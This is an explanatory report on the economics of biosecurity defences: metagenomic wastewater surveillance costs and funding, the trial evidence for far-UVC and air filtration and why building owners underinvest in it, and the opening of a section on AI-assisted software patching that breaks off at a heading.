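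Detection depends heavily on the type of sample. One sewage sample can cover hundreds of thousands of people, but *Wastewater Metavirome Diversity* notes that most of the genetic material in it belongs to bacteria, and most of the viruses infect bacteria rather than people. A nasal swab contains far more of a respiratory virus, but it covers only one person. Aircraft waste can link a virus to a flight route, but most of the evidence is about SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes Covid. *Aircraft and Airport Wastewater Surveillance for Public Health Preparedness* rates the evidence for other targets as limited.

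### How many people would be infected first

The best-known estimates come from the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a SecureBio project renamed SecureBio Detection in March 2026. In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for pathogen early detection*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues (2023) gathered ten large sets of sewage data. On average, only about one read in 440,000 came from a virus that infects humans.

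For four of the datasets, they could also estimate from health records how many local people had each virus at the time. They used a statistical model to relate the two. When 1% of people caught SARS-CoV-2 in a week, the virus made up somewhere between one in ten million and one in ten billion reads, depending on which study the data came from. They then calculated how much sequencing a site would need:

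weekly reads ≈ K / (100 × R × C)

K is the number of reads from the virus needed to raise the alarm. R is the virus's share of all reads when 1% of people catch it in a week, and C is the share of the population infected so far. If the alarm takes 100 reads and should sound before 1% have been infected, detecting a virus like SARS-CoV-2 takes about 10 billion reads a week on average. At $5,500 per billion, that is $2.9 million a year for one site. Detecting a virus like norovirus, which is much more abundant in sewage, would cost $19,000 a year.

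The estimates behind the average vary widely. Detecting the SARS-CoV-2-like virus would cost $200,000 or $390,000 a year with the methods of two of the earlier studies, but $320 million with those of a third. Grimm and colleagues suspect that laboratory protocols, sampling methods and local sewers account for much of the difference. A new network could choose the better protocols, so its costs should be nearer the bottom of the range, although it would have no control over the sewers. The estimates leave out costs that do not grow with the number of reads, such as part of the expense of collecting samples.

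Sequencing has become cheaper since then. *Scaling the NAO's Stealth Pathogen Early-Warning System* puts it at under $1,000 per billion read pairs, although Grimm and colleagues' higher figure also includes laboratory preparation and staff. Jeff Kaufman, who co-leads the project, has estimated what it would take to catch a new pathogen much earlier, and the Institute for Progress has published simulation-based estimates for airports. The figures below are for different systems and populations, so they are only roughly comparable.

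| System | Yearly cost | Share infected before detection |
|---|---|---|
| One sewage site, virus like SARS-CoV-2 (Grimm and colleagues) | $2.9 million | 1% of residents |
| System for a new pathogen (Kaufman) | About $10 million | 0.1% |
| Aircraft waste at six airports (IFP) | $10 million | 0.04% of travellers |
| Nasal swabs at 20 airports (IFP) | $44 million | 0.015% of air travellers |

In a city of a million people, 1% means 10,000 infections before anyone knows. The airport figures look much better, but they are for travellers. Testing arriving passengers might well detect an outbreak that began abroad while it was still rare at home, but swabbing people landing in Chicago would be a poor way to detect a virus released there.

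### What a smaller budget costs

Grimm and colleagues' formula also shows what happens when a network cannot afford enough sequencing. If n is the number of reads a week, the share of people infected when the alarm sounds is

C = K / (100 × R × n)

If the network cuts its sequencing by a factor f, then C is f times as large. When total infections double every T days, they take T × log₂(f) days to grow by a factor of f, so

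delay = T × log₂(f)

A tenfold cut therefore costs about 3.3 doublings.

| Sequencing that remains | Infections at the alarm | Delay if infections double every 3 days | Delay if they double every 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 2 times as many | 3 days | 7 days |
| One quarter | 4 times as many | 6 days | 14 days |
| One tenth | 10 times as many | 10 days | 23 days |
| One hundredth | 100 times as many | 20 days | 47 days |

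A tenfold cut means ten times as many people are infected at the alarm (second column), whether the virus takes ten days or a year to infect them. The delay understates this harm because it grows only with the logarithm of the cut, and for a fast virus it is only a matter of days.

The result assumes that the alarm needs a fixed number of reads, that the virus's share of reads rises in proportion to new infections, and that infections grow at a steady rate. The last assumption fails once a large part of the population has been infected. If a network would have raised the alarm when 20% of people had been infected, a tenfold cut in sequencing would move that threshold to an impossible 200%, so the network could miss the virus entirely. The formula also assumes that the network keeps all its sites and sequences each sample less deeply. If it closes sites instead, the delay depends on where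 the outbreak starts.

It also compares amounts of sequencing rather than budgets, which understates the effect of a budget cut. Suppose a network spends $10 million a year, including $2 million on staff and buildings that it cannot cut. Halving the budget reduces spending on sequencing from $8 million to $3 million, a loss of about 1.4 doublings rather than one.

Transporting and processing samples adds a separate delay. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation gave SecureBio $17.2 million, partly to cut the time between collecting a sample and getting a usable result from fourteen days to three. If infections double every three days, saving those eleven days speeds detection as much as a nearly thirteenfold increase in sequencing. For a slow virus that doubles every month, the equivalent increase is less than a third. Because this network is also meant to detect something like a faster-spreading HIV,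 it needs the extra sequencing as well.

The grant should pay for some of those too. SecureBio's laboratory can process more than 80 samples a week but has been processing far fewer, because the disposable parts for the sequencing machines cost too much. The target is now 80 billion read pairs a week. The observatory earlier estimated that it would typically take three runs a week on a large sequencer to flag a virus that sheds like influenza before about 2% of people in the monitored areas had caught it. If each run produces about 25 billion read pairs, as the sequencer's model name suggests, three runs would produce about 75 billion, which is close to the new target. This would be a real warning, but in a monitored city of a million people it would come after up to 20,000 infections.

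### Why so few people would buy it

The people who pay for a warning about a new virus can't practically keep it to themselves. Once one city tells its residents to wear masks, everyone else hears about it too. The network is also partly a best-shot good, since one convincing detection anywhere is enough to alert the world. A government in South America benefits from a detection in Boston without owning a sequencer.

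Reporting an outbreak can also hurt the place that reports it. After South Africa reported the Omicron variant of SARS-CoV-2 in November 2021, many countries restricted travel from southern Africa within days. Suppose one of the ten cities gains 30 from the warning network but has a one-in-ten chance of being the first to report an outbreak, which would cost it 400 in lost visitors and trade. Its expected loss of 40 is larger than its gain, so the council would do better to refuse the network even if it were free. Instead of a subsidy for equipment, the council would need compensation for reporting, or some assurance that other places would not punish it.

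Withholding the location can avoid the problem, but it makes the data less useful. Simon Grimm, who works on pathogen detection at SecureBio, writes in rebuilding.tech's *Accelerating the Defensive Deployment of Pathogen Sequencing* that programmes run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, routinely omit the county or country a sample came from, for fear of encouraging discrimination. He wants the government to require this information. Analysts would then know where to look, but the places identified would have more to lose.

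There is a private market for related services. *Reinforcing biosecurity*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, puts the bio-detection industry at €15.6 billion in 2024. The industry includes companies such as Airfinity, which collects and analyses health data to track diseases. These companies can charge for analysis, but that doesn't mean they would pay to sequence a country's sewage. The Institute for Progress argues that companies have limited commercial reasons to generate and share sequencing data on a large scale. It compares the situation to weather forecasting, where the government paid for the radars and gave the data away, and private companies then used it to build better forecasts.

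Hospitals are probably the most likely paying customers. A doctor who cannot work out why a patient is struggling to breathe has a good reason to sequence a sample, and the result could also feed a warning system. Britain's National Health Service has started a programme with Oxford Nanopore Technologies to diagnose severe respiratory illness this way. This is another example of bundling, with diagnosis as the private product. It works less well against a virus that spreads for months before anyone feels ill, because nobody goes to hospital with it during that time.

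Free-riding may not be the whole explanation for the lack of money. *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens*, from the RAND research institute, says that uncertainty about cost and performance limits investment. The 1,600-fold range in Grimm and colleagues' estimates makes this easy to believe. Grimm's policy brief adds that the CDC has split into units devoted to particular known pathogens, so no unit is clearly responsible for a method that detects all of them at once. Both explanations seem plausible, and neither rules out free-riding. Better evidence about costs is itself a public good, since any government can use it once somebody has paid for the trials.

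### What is running, what Congress has funded and what is only proposed

SecureBio and its partners run the network through a coalition called CASPER. At the end of October 2025 it processed sewage from twenty US cities, including Boston, Chicago and Sacramento. Two weeks later, the Nucleic Acid Observatory (2025) reported 31 sites and said it was also collecting 300 to 800 nasal swabs a week in Boston. The main funders are philanthropic. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, pays for most of SecureBio's work and some of the sequencing at the University of Missouri, and Inkfish supports two of the university laboratories.

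OpenAI is a funder with an interest in the subject, because SecureBio also tests OpenAI's models for biological risks. SecureBio restricts the grant to detection, keeps the leadership and budgets of its detection and model-testing teams separate, and says the grant does not limit what it can publish. It also acknowledges that robustly protecting a whole country would take significantly more money.

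The federal government already collects many more samples, but it mostly tests them for known pathogens. The CDC's National Wastewater Surveillance System covers more than 100 million people, and a separate programme collects swabs from international travellers and wastewater from their flights. Friedman, Morfino and Ernst (2025) describe how the CDC built the airport programme with a biotech company and an airport spa group. Private partners run parts of both systems, which together cost $37 million a year, according to Grimm's brief. CBS News found aircraft wastewater testing at only four of the estimated 333 airports that receive international passengers.

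Even existing sewage collection lacks secure funding. The Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up* (2026) reported in May that the money would run out unless Congress added more in the next budget. In a letter published by the National Environmental Health Association (NEHA), a group of health and environmental organisations asked for at least $120 million for 2027. Metagenomic sequencing could use the same samples, so ending collection would make a later expansion slower and more expensive.

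The CDC's plan for that expansion is Biothreat Radar, which would look for many pathogens at once, including at airports and other ports of entry. Its progress through the budget has been slow:

- **Fiscal year 2026.** The CDC linked the plan to a $66 million request for Advanced Molecular Detection, its genomic sequencing programme, in a passage quoted by The New American's *CDC’s Biothreat Radar*, a hostile account of the plan. Congress then gave the sequencing programme its first increase since 2023, as the American Society for Microbiology reported in ASM's statement on the 2026 budget. An increase for the whole programme does not show how much, if any, went to Biothreat Radar.
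- **Fiscal year 2027.** The CDC again asked for money to develop and deploy the system. A House committee approved funds for it in a bill that passed 34 to 28 along party lines, but when R&D World reported the vote, the Senate committee had not yet produced its version. Scientific societies asked for $175 million for the sequencing programme in ASM's request for 2027.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes spending up to $100 million a year on a federal system. Besides the airport programmes, it wants $26 million for sequencing samples from patients who tested negative for known pathogens. The proposal has to compete for money within an agency whose core budget the administration wants to set at $5.485 billion in 2027. That budget was between about $6.5 and $8 billion throughout the decade before 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

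In September 2026, Julie Brewer, a senior official in the Department of Homeland Security's science directorate, promised "large investments" in biosurveillance, according to FedScoop's *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (2026). The directorate is considering test sites in Austin, Miami and Seattle, in addition to New York, where about sixteen detection technologies are being tested in the subway. FedScoop gives no total for the investments. ExecutiveGov (2026) describes a related department competition, with prizes of up to $999,990 for algorithms that find threats in metagenomic data. These algorithms need a steady supply of sequencing reads, which the prizes do not fund.

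In January 2025, the EU launched a dashboard that combines wastewater data from its member states, but it tracks only three known pathogens. The EU has also committed €24 million to a rapid sequencing test for patients. The Centre for Future Generations reports a Nucleic Acid Observatory estimate that €20 to €50 million a year could pay for monitoring sewage at every port of entry in the EU and the US combined. A 2022 estimate for the US alone was about €1 billion. Cheaper sequencing explains part of the difference, but many of the low figures come from one group, whose members want a larger programme. An independent estimate would make the case for public money much stronger.

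### Warnings without a response, and false alarms

A warning only helps if somebody acts on it. The Center for Health Security (2026), a research centre at Johns Hopkins University, argues that without trained staff and agreed response plans, Biothreat Radar could become "an expensive data generator". The Center wants governments to train staff and agree on plans while they build the sensors.

In 2013, Israeli health officials found poliovirus in sewage and vaccinated children before any became paralysed. But polio was a known virus with an existing vaccine. For a new virus, the first response would be masks, tests, clean air and staying at home, while researchers started work on a vaccine. RAND researchers, whose estimate the Centre for Future Generations cites, calculated that five more days of warning in the Covid pandemic would have cut deaths from 149 to 134 per 100,000 people. If infections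 double every three days, a network that cuts its sequencing by a little over two-thirds loses five days of warning.

Surveillance is harder to fund on its own because an early warning does little for a city with no masks in store. Stockpiled masks are also less useful if the warning comes late, so the agencies responsible for surveillance and for stockpiles each have some reason to wait until the other is funded. This dependence is a reason to fund both, since a vaccine programme cannot start until somebody has found the virus.

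False alarms are a more awkward problem because dangerous outbreaks are so rare. Suppose a network raises one false alarm a month and a dangerous outbreak occurs once in ten years. Officials would see 120 false alarms for every real one, and they would probably start ignoring the alarms well before the tenth year. Grimm argues that a false alarm which officials resolve quickly does much less harm than a missed outbreak. This is right if the first response is cheap. *High-throughput sequencing reveals the virome characteristics of wastewater in Gansu Province, China* recommends taking another sample after an unexpected signal and confirming the result with a different method, such as PCR. The laboratory can design the PCR test from the sequence it already has.

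Demanding stronger evidence before raising the alarm delays detection, just as cutting the budget does. In Grimm and colleagues' formula, requiring 200 reads instead of 100 delays detection by one doubling of the virus, the same delay as halving the sequencing. Waiting for confirmation also takes time. A health department that can test a second sample within a day can use a sensitive alarm, but one that needs two weeks may have to choose between closing schools on weak evidence and letting the virus double several more times.

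## Far-UVC and air filtration: a benefit shared between the building and everyone else

Equipment that cleans indoor air can work from the first day of an outbreak, even against a virus that no laboratory has sequenced, as long as it is already installed and switched on. Masks and tests help only once somebody has noticed the outbreak. Unlike the sewage network, air-cleaning equipment also gives buyers their own reason to pay, because people in a building with cleaner air may catch fewer colds and their employer may lose fewer working days. How strong that reason is depends on how much ordinary illness the equipment prevents, and the trials so far are much less impressive than the laboratory results.

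### Three ways to clean the air in a room

People with a respiratory infection breathe out particles that carry the virus. The larger ones soon fall, but the smaller ones can float for hours and infect someone on the far side of the room. There are three main ways to deal with them:

- **Ventilation** replaces indoor air with outdoor air, and the virus leaves with it. The building then has to heat or cool the new air.
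- **Filtration** uses a fan to push room air through a dense mat of fibres. HEPA filters, the usual choice for portable units, catch nearly all the particles that pass through them.
- **Germicidal ultraviolet light** damages the virus so that it can no longer infect anyone. Conventional lamps, at 254 nanometres, can burn skin and eyes, so installers enclose them in a box with a fan or aim them above people's heads. Far-UVC, at about 222 nanometres, can shine on the part of the room where people sit.

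Engineers compare all three in equivalent air changes per hour:

equivalent air changes = clean air supplied per hour / volume of the room

A room of 200 cubic metres that gets 400 cubic metres of outdoor air an hour has two air changes an hour. A filter unit that delivers another 400 cubic metres of filtered air an hour adds two more. A far-UVC lamp counts as ten if it inactivates viruses as fast as ten air changes an hour would remove them, even though it supplies no air.

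One air change removes only about 63% of the virus in the air, because the new air mixes with the old. After t hours at n air changes per hour, the share left is e^(−nt). Once an infectious person has left, removing 99% of the virus takes 2.3 hours at two air changes per hour and 23 minutes at twelve.

### One infectious person in a classroom

The Wells-Riley model, which epidemiologists developed for measles, uses air changes to estimate the risk of infection. It measures virus in quanta, where one quantum is the dose that would infect about 63% of the people who inhaled it.

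Suppose one person in the 200-cubic-metre classroom emits 25 quanta an hour. With two air changes, 400 cubic metres of clean air dilute those 25 quanta every hour, so the air settles at 25/400 = 0.0625 quanta per cubic metre. A pupil who breathes 0.5 cubic metres an hour for six hours takes in 3 cubic metres of air, and therefore 0.1875 quanta. Her risk of infection is 1 − e^(−0.1875), or about 17%. In general,

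P = 1 − e^(−Iqpt/Q)

where I is the number of infectious people, q the quanta each emits per hour, p the air each occupant breathes per hour, t the number of hours and Q the clean air supplied per hour. With twelve air changes, Q is 2,400 and the risk falls to about 3%.

| Equivalent air changes per hour | Clean air (cubic metres per hour) | Risk to each pupil | Expected infections among 25 pupils |
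|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 17% | 4.3 |
| 4 | 800 | 9% | 2.2 |
| 6 | 1,200 | 6% | 1.5 |
| 12 | 2,400 | 3% | 0.8 |
| 24 | 4,800 | 1.6% | 0.4 |

The first two extra air changes prevent two infections, while going from 12 to 24 prevents only 0.4. An office's second air cleaner is therefore usually worth less to it than the first. Achieving Buterin's tenfold cut in transmission through clean air alone would take about 22 air changes in this classroom.

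The model assumes that the air is perfectly mixed, that nobody is immune and that all infection comes through the shared air. The last assumption matters most. Suppose each pupil also has a 10% risk from talking to the infectious person at close range, where a filter across the room does little. Going from two air changes to twelve then cuts her total risk from 25% to 13%, a reduction of about half instead of four-fifths.

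### What the equipment does to the air

*Exploring Far-UVC*, a summary of a report by the non-profit Blueprint Biosecurity, highlights a study in which far-UVC lamps in a test chamber achieved the equivalent of 184 air changes an hour. The CDC recommends at least five, and a hospital operating room needs 20. At 184, the risk in the classroom would be about 0.2%.

But the results vary widely between experiments. Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026), in *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, cite one study of airborne bacteria that found 35 to 184 equivalent air changes at light levels of 0.1 to 2.7 microwatts per square centimetre. Another study, of viruses in an occupied space, found 1,480 at 0.82 microwatts. Per unit of light, the second result is at least five times as strong as the first. Some variation is natural because microbes differ in how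 easily light inactivates them. But a school that wanted twelve air changes could not work out from these figures how many lamps to buy.

Filters in real classrooms have had smaller effects. Julin, Elgersma and colleagues (2026), in *Air purifiers in classrooms for infection control*, tested portable purifiers in three rooms of a Norwegian adult education school. At a fan speed quiet enough for teaching, the purifiers reduced fine particles by 29%. In a well-mixed room with steady sources of particles, this means the total removal rate rose to about 1.4 times its original level. Going from two air changes an hour to twelve would raise it to six times. In a study of two Swiss secondary school classes, *Air cleaners and respiratory infections in schools*, particles fell by 77%, which corresponds to about 4.3 times the original removal rate.

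### What it does to infections

The largest trial in care homes found no benefit. Hay, Brierley and colleagues (2026), in *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes*, randomly assigned 91 English homes to receive HEPA filters or carry on as usual for one winter. Homes with filters got up to five for communal rooms and up to sixteen for bedrooms. Among 1,158 participating residents, the rate of respiratory infections was 8% lower in homes with filters. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, ran from 36% lower to 33% higher.

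Residents with filters only in the homes' communal rooms took antibiotics on fewer days and had fewer days of fever, delirium or physical decline. Hay and colleagues think these differences are probably false positives, because they tested many outcomes.

Air-quality scientists quickly criticised the trial. In CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?*, Joseph Allen of Harvard and Linsey Marr of Virginia Tech separately estimate that the filters provided only one or two air changes an hour. Allen also suspects that many filters were off, because a filter counted as properly used if it was running at a fifth of checks. This second criticism is weaker, because staff records show the typical filter in use on 97% of days, although no researcher visited to check.

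In the classroom model, adding one air change to a room that already has two would cut the risk from 17% to 12%, a fall of about 31%. The trial could reliably detect a 50% reduction, and its result is compatible with one of 31%, so the filters could have worked just as the model predicts without producing a clear result. Hay, quoted in the University of Bristol's *Portable air filters don't cut infection rates in care homes*, therefore goes too far when he says the study has "clearly shown" that the filters do not prevent infections there. But he makes a good practical point that stronger units are noisier and draughtier, and he doubts that residents would accept them. Bigger filters might also fail to prevent infection from close contact, and his team knows of no data on how much infection spreads that way.

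Conventional germicidal light has a similar record. *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, 2025) tested 179 devices in the corridors, lobbies and dining rooms of four Australian care homes. Matched zones in each home took turns having the devices on for six weeks, over seven cycles. There were 227 infections with the light on and 248 with it off. The infection rate with the light on was 0.91 times the rate with it off, with an interval from 0.77 to 1.09, so the difference could easily be chance. A second analysis, of the trend over 110 weeks, found a statistically significant 12.2% reduction in infections. It deserves less weight because the researchers added it after the pandemic had forced them to extend the trial.

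The most striking result for far-UVC itself comes from a much weaker study. Kristensen and colleagues compared two Danish care homes that had lamps, one in its common rooms only and the other in its bedrooms as well, with ten homes that had none. They did not assign the homes at random. Hospital-treated infections were 88% lower in the home with lamps only in its common rooms, but 31% lower in the home with more lamps, and the smaller difference could be due to chance. If the lamps had caused the 88% difference, adding more should not have made them less effective. The home with fewer lamps also cleaned its common rooms daily, while the other cleaned them only weekly. One author works for the company that made the lamps. Kristensen and colleagues call the results preliminary and want a randomised trial.

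The evidence from schools is a little more encouraging. The Swiss classes had 22 absences for respiratory infection without air cleaners and 13 with them, but there were only 38 pupils, so the difference could be due to chance. *The effect of air purifiers in schools*, a randomised trial, found that purifiers reduced absence by 17%. Julin and colleagues describe what seems to be an earlier draft of the same Italian study, which put the figure at 12.5% with less certainty. Pupils in that trial breathed less fine dust as well as less virus, and dust alone can cause coughs and asthma attacks. The school benefits from fewer absences either way, but purifiers would help stop a pandemic only if they reduced infection.

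A trial in the north-eastern United States tested classroom air directly for viruses. Researchers gave 200 classrooms in 39 schools either a HEPA purifier or an identical machine without a working filter. Powers Health's *HEPA air purifiers don't get rid of airborne viruses in classrooms* (2025) reports that the real purifiers reduced the variety of viruses in the air by 33% but did not lower the total amount. Britain has finished a school trial of both filters and ultraviolet light, which *Class-ACT* (Noakes, Burridge and colleagues, 2025) presents as a response to calls for such equipment after Covid. In July 2026, Julin and colleagues were still waiting for the trial's full findings.

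Two trials should provide better evidence on ultraviolet light. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* describes a trial of 848 devices in twelve French nursing homes, some with hidden filters that block the light so that nobody knows which are active. The trial's second winter ended in April 2026. *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)* describes a Canadian trial that compares far-UVC lamps with identical-looking placebo lamps over three years. Until results from such trials are available, the case that far-UVC prevents infections in ordinary buildings rests mainly on physics and chamber studies.

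Even good equipment may disappoint if people are often infected outside the rooms it protects. In the early 1940s William Wells put ultraviolet lamps in Philadelphia schools and found much less measles in the classrooms that had them. Later trials elsewhere did not reproduce this result, probably because many pupils caught measles outside the classroom, for instance on the school bus.

### Skin, eyes and ozone

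Far-UVC is safer than conventional germicidal light because it mostly stops in the skin's outer layer of dead cells and, in the eye, barely gets past the tears and the outermost cells of the cornea. Far-UVC lamps also emit a little light at longer, more harmful wavelengths, so good ones include a filter to block it.

Kristensen and colleagues cite studies that found far-UVC safe within official limits. Their lamps had to stay below a daily dose of 23 millijoules per square centimetre. A person under constant light of 0.8 microwatts per square centimetre would reach that limit in eight hours. The average intensity in the Danish rooms was slightly higher, so the installers tilted the lamps, switched them on and off in cycles and modelled where residents would be. American industrial hygienists adopted much higher limits in 2022, about seven times as high for eyes, which would let an installer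 use more light. Evidence on years of daily exposure is thinner, and the Danish trial adds little because the researchers discarded their side-effect questionnaires as too poor.

Ozone may be the harder problem. Light at 222 nanometres splits oxygen molecules, and the fragments can form ozone, which irritates the lungs. Ozone also reacts with vapours from cleaning products and perfumes to make other pollutants. Ventilation removes ozone, so it builds up most in poorly ventilated rooms, where the lamps would otherwise be most useful. In preliminary measurements in the Danish homes, ozone levels were too low for the instrument to detect. Most earlier measurements came from small, empty rooms. The team has since taken fuller measurements in occupied buildings and will report them separately.

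### The owner pays and others gain

People outside a building may gain as much from its clean air as the people inside. If each infected employee would pass a cold to one person at home or on the train, preventing one infection at work prevents at least two illnesses. The employer sees only the employee's illness in its sick-leave records.

Even inside the building, some of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it. In a rented office, the landlord usually controls the ventilation and would pay to improve it, but the tenant company gains if its staff take less sick leave. If the company offers no sick pay, some of that gain goes to employees, who lose fewer wages. A school pays for its own filters, but parents miss less work to look after sick children. A care home also pays for its own, but its residents stay healthier and the health service treats fewer of them. Economists call this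 a split incentive, and it also explains why landlords are slow to insulate flats whose tenants pay the heating bills.

A landlord could recover the cost through higher rent, but only if tenants can tell that the air is cleaner. Cheap carbon dioxide meters show whether a room gets enough outdoor air, but not whether a filter is working. In the Swiss classrooms, particles fell by 77% while carbon dioxide did not change. A particle sensor would show the effect of a filter but miss that of an ultraviolet lamp, because an inactivated virus is still a particle. Tenants who cannot check the difference have little reason to pay extra, and an honest landlord cannot easily prove that she hasn't switched the lamps off to save electricity.

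Running a filter unit also costs more over five years than buying it. Hay and colleagues price a unit at about £240, with £27 a year for electricity and £62 a year for replacement filters. The five-year total is £685, and nearly two-thirds of that is running costs. A grant that covers only the purchase would leave the school or care home to pay for electricity and replacement filters.

### Would ordinary illness repay the cost?

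The published estimates point in opposite directions, mainly because their authors believe different things about how well the filters work.

*The effect of air purifiers in schools* gives the most favourable estimate. Each day of absence avoided cost about €6.90, and the benefits were worth about 9.5 times the cost, even without counting any improvement in learning. For a class of 20 with a 200-day school year and the absence rate of about 5.6% implied by the earlier draft, a 17% reduction would save roughly 38 pupil-days a year, at a cost of about €260 and with benefits of about €2,500. On these figures, preventing ordinary illness should be enough to justify the purifiers for society as a whole, even without the threat of a pandemic. But the school would pay the €260, and most of the benefits would probably go to families.

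Whether air filters are worth buying for care homes depends on how many infections they prevent, which nobody has measured precisely enough. Hay and colleagues estimate that 15 filters would cost a home £10,275 over five years, or £154 million for every home in England, and they count not buying them as a saving of about £30 million a year. But they accept that they could not rule out a 25% reduction in respiratory infections. With that reduction, a home with 35 residents and about one infection each per winter would avoid nine infections for about £2,055 a year, or roughly £230 each. That would be cheap if even a few of the nine would have led to a hospital stay. If the true reduction were the trial's best estimate of 8%, each infection avoided would cost about £700. The home itself would gain mainly from fewer staff absences, which the trial did not show either.

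Far-UVC is even harder to judge. One of the Danish homes needed 96 lamps for 89 residents. At an assumed price of $1,000 each, the lamps would cost $96,000 before installation and electricity. *Efficacy of a far ultraviolet-C light technology for decontamination of surfaces*, a study of care-home bedrooms, reports that the lamps were useful against contamination but that fitting many rooms might cost too much. The cost per person would be lower in a public lobby, where one set of lamps protects hundreds of visitors, but most of those visitors would not pay the owner anything extra for the protection.

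Preventing seasonal illness could therefore give building owners a reason to pay for some clean air, but not enough. A school that goes from two air changes an hour to four prevents about half the infections it would have had with two. Going from four to twelve is worth less to the school in an ordinary winter, though it might matter enormously during an outbreak of a worse disease.

### What is in place in 2026

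Few buildings seem to have much of this equipment. Five of the 91 English care homes were already using an air filter when they applied to join the trial. The sample may slightly understate ownership, because homes unwilling to remove their filters could not take part, but the University of Bristol also says that few British care homes have them.

The most relevant technical standard is Standard 241, published in 2023 by ASHRAE, the engineering society that writes most US ventilation standards. To control infectious particles indoors, it requires a set supply of clean air per person, which owners can provide with any mix of ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light. Classrooms need 20 litres per second per person. The example classroom, with 26 people, would need 1,872 cubic metres an hour, or about nine equivalent air changes, which would bring the risk down to 4%. The requirement applies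 only while a building is in a special mode for periods of high infection risk, so an owner could comply without running the equipment all year.

ASHRAE cannot enforce its standards. They bind an owner only if a government, a building code or a contract adopts them, and no American state appears to have made Standard 241 a general requirement for existing buildings. The lamps are also loosely regulated. *Exploring Far-UVC* says that the Food and Drug Administration does not oversee them. The Environmental Protection Agency treats germicidal lamps as pesticide devices, so sellers must not make false claims, but they can sell a lamp without first proving that it works.

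Public money is going mainly into research. ARPA-H, a US agency that funds ambitious health projects, has committed up to $156 million over five years to its BREATHE programme, according to its *BREATHE research teams kick off efforts to enhance indoor air quality*. Four teams are building sensors that detect microbes in the air and trigger responses such as more ventilation. They will test their systems in 60 schools, three Mayo Clinic emergency departments, military medical centres and several day nurseries. Such sensors could eventually let tenants see the air quality they are paying for.

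The teams have to cut respiratory illness by 25% among the people who use these buildings and provide a 10% return on investment, with up to four years of data to check both. In 2026 ARPA-H reported working prototypes, but the installations were still to come. ARPA-H puts the healthcare costs of poor indoor air in the United States at over $180 billion a year, including the costs of asthma and other chronic disease. If the teams count savings to patients and insurers towards the 10%, a system could meet the target and still lose money for the school that bought it.

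The most developed plan for far-UVC is Blueprint Biosecurity's *Blueprint for Far-UVC* (2025), which recommends research on how to install the lamps, what they do to living tissue and indoor air, and whether they prevent illness in real buildings. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, lists a planned randomised trial in about 50 settings and a study by the US National Academies. Doing this research first seems right, since few owners will buy hundreds of lamps based only on results from test chambers. But the plan largely leaves out the large purchasing programme that would have to follow.

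Some funders in this field wonder whether far-UVC gets too much attention compared with conventional germicidal lamps. In the online discussion *Are far-UVC interventions overhyped?*, a contributor who had worked on a report about far-UVC defends funders' interest in it but agrees that conventional lamps are useful. Conventional lamps have an advantage in rooms with high ceilings, where they can clean the air above people's heads without the need for more research on exposure, but they are less useful in low-ceilinged offices.

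### How water, sprinklers and smoke-free rooms became normal

Supporters of clean indoor air often compare it to clean water. In 1908 Jersey City began chlorinating its water supply continuously, and other American cities soon did the same. A single treatment plant protected everyone on the network, and the water company already had customers to bill. Households didn't have to buy anything, learn anything or persuade a landlord. Air has no central supply, so somebody must clean it in every building, and often in every room.

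Fire sprinklers are a closer match, because they too are installed in individual buildings and protect the neighbours. Their early spread owed a lot to insurers, such as the mutual companies in New England that charged textile mills less for installing sprinklers in the late nineteenth century. These insurers paid for the fires, knew which building had burned and could inspect the pipes. An insurer that covers sick leave rarely knows where an employee caught flu, so it cannot reward a particular building's owner for preventing it. Sprinklers have spread least where the owner's own gain seemed small. An American model code has required them in new one- and two-family houses since 2009, but most states dropped the requirement when they adopted the code.

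Once researchers had shown that second-hand smoke harmed non-smokers, governments could treat indoor smoking as a danger that one person imposed on others. Ireland banned smoking in nearly all workplaces, including pubs, in 2004. Publicans feared losing business, but they did not have to buy equipment, and any customer could see or smell a violation. Someone with a cold also puts others at risk, but usually without choosing to, and nobody in the room can see whether the air is safe.

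All three changes had stronger evidence behind them than filters or far-UVC have now. If a legislature cited the physics to justify requiring cleaner air, the building industry would respond with the care-home trials. Building codes also apply mostly to new construction, so a city that adopted Standard 241 might see no change in most of its classrooms until somebody renovated them.

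## Automated patching: finding flaws is funded better than fixing and installing

Software repair may be the defence that AI could most easily make cheap everywhere. A school needs a filter in every classroom, but a programmer only has to write a patch once, and many phones and browsers install patches automatically overnight. AI companies now find thousands of flaws in other people's software, and some publish how many the developers have repaired, so we can see which stage delays the work.

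### From flaw to installed patch

Most large programs contain open-source code, which anyone can read, copy and change without paying. Each open-source project has maintainers, who look after the code and decide which changes to merge into the official version. Getting rid of a flaw takes five steps:

| Step | Who does it | Who pays | How far AI has automated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | AI companies, security firms, hobbyists, the developers themselves | AI and software companies, bounty schemes, research agencies | Largely, though people still check many of the results |
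| Write the patch | Maintainers, or a company's own engineers | The engineers' employer, or nobody if the maintainers are volunteers | Partly |
| Review and merge it | Maintainers | As above | AI tools test patches, but a person usually decides |
| Release it | Maintainers, then companies that use the code in their products | As above | Scripts do the packaging and people choose the timing |
| Install it | Whoever runs the machine | Whoever runs the machine | Very little, though some devices have long updated themselves |

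Finding flaws attracts money because it benefits the finder. An AI company that finds a thousand flaws also advertises its model, and a security firm may win customers. A volunteer who writes the patch may receive only thanks. Millions of organisations, from large banks to small water companies, must each pay for installation from their own budgets.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

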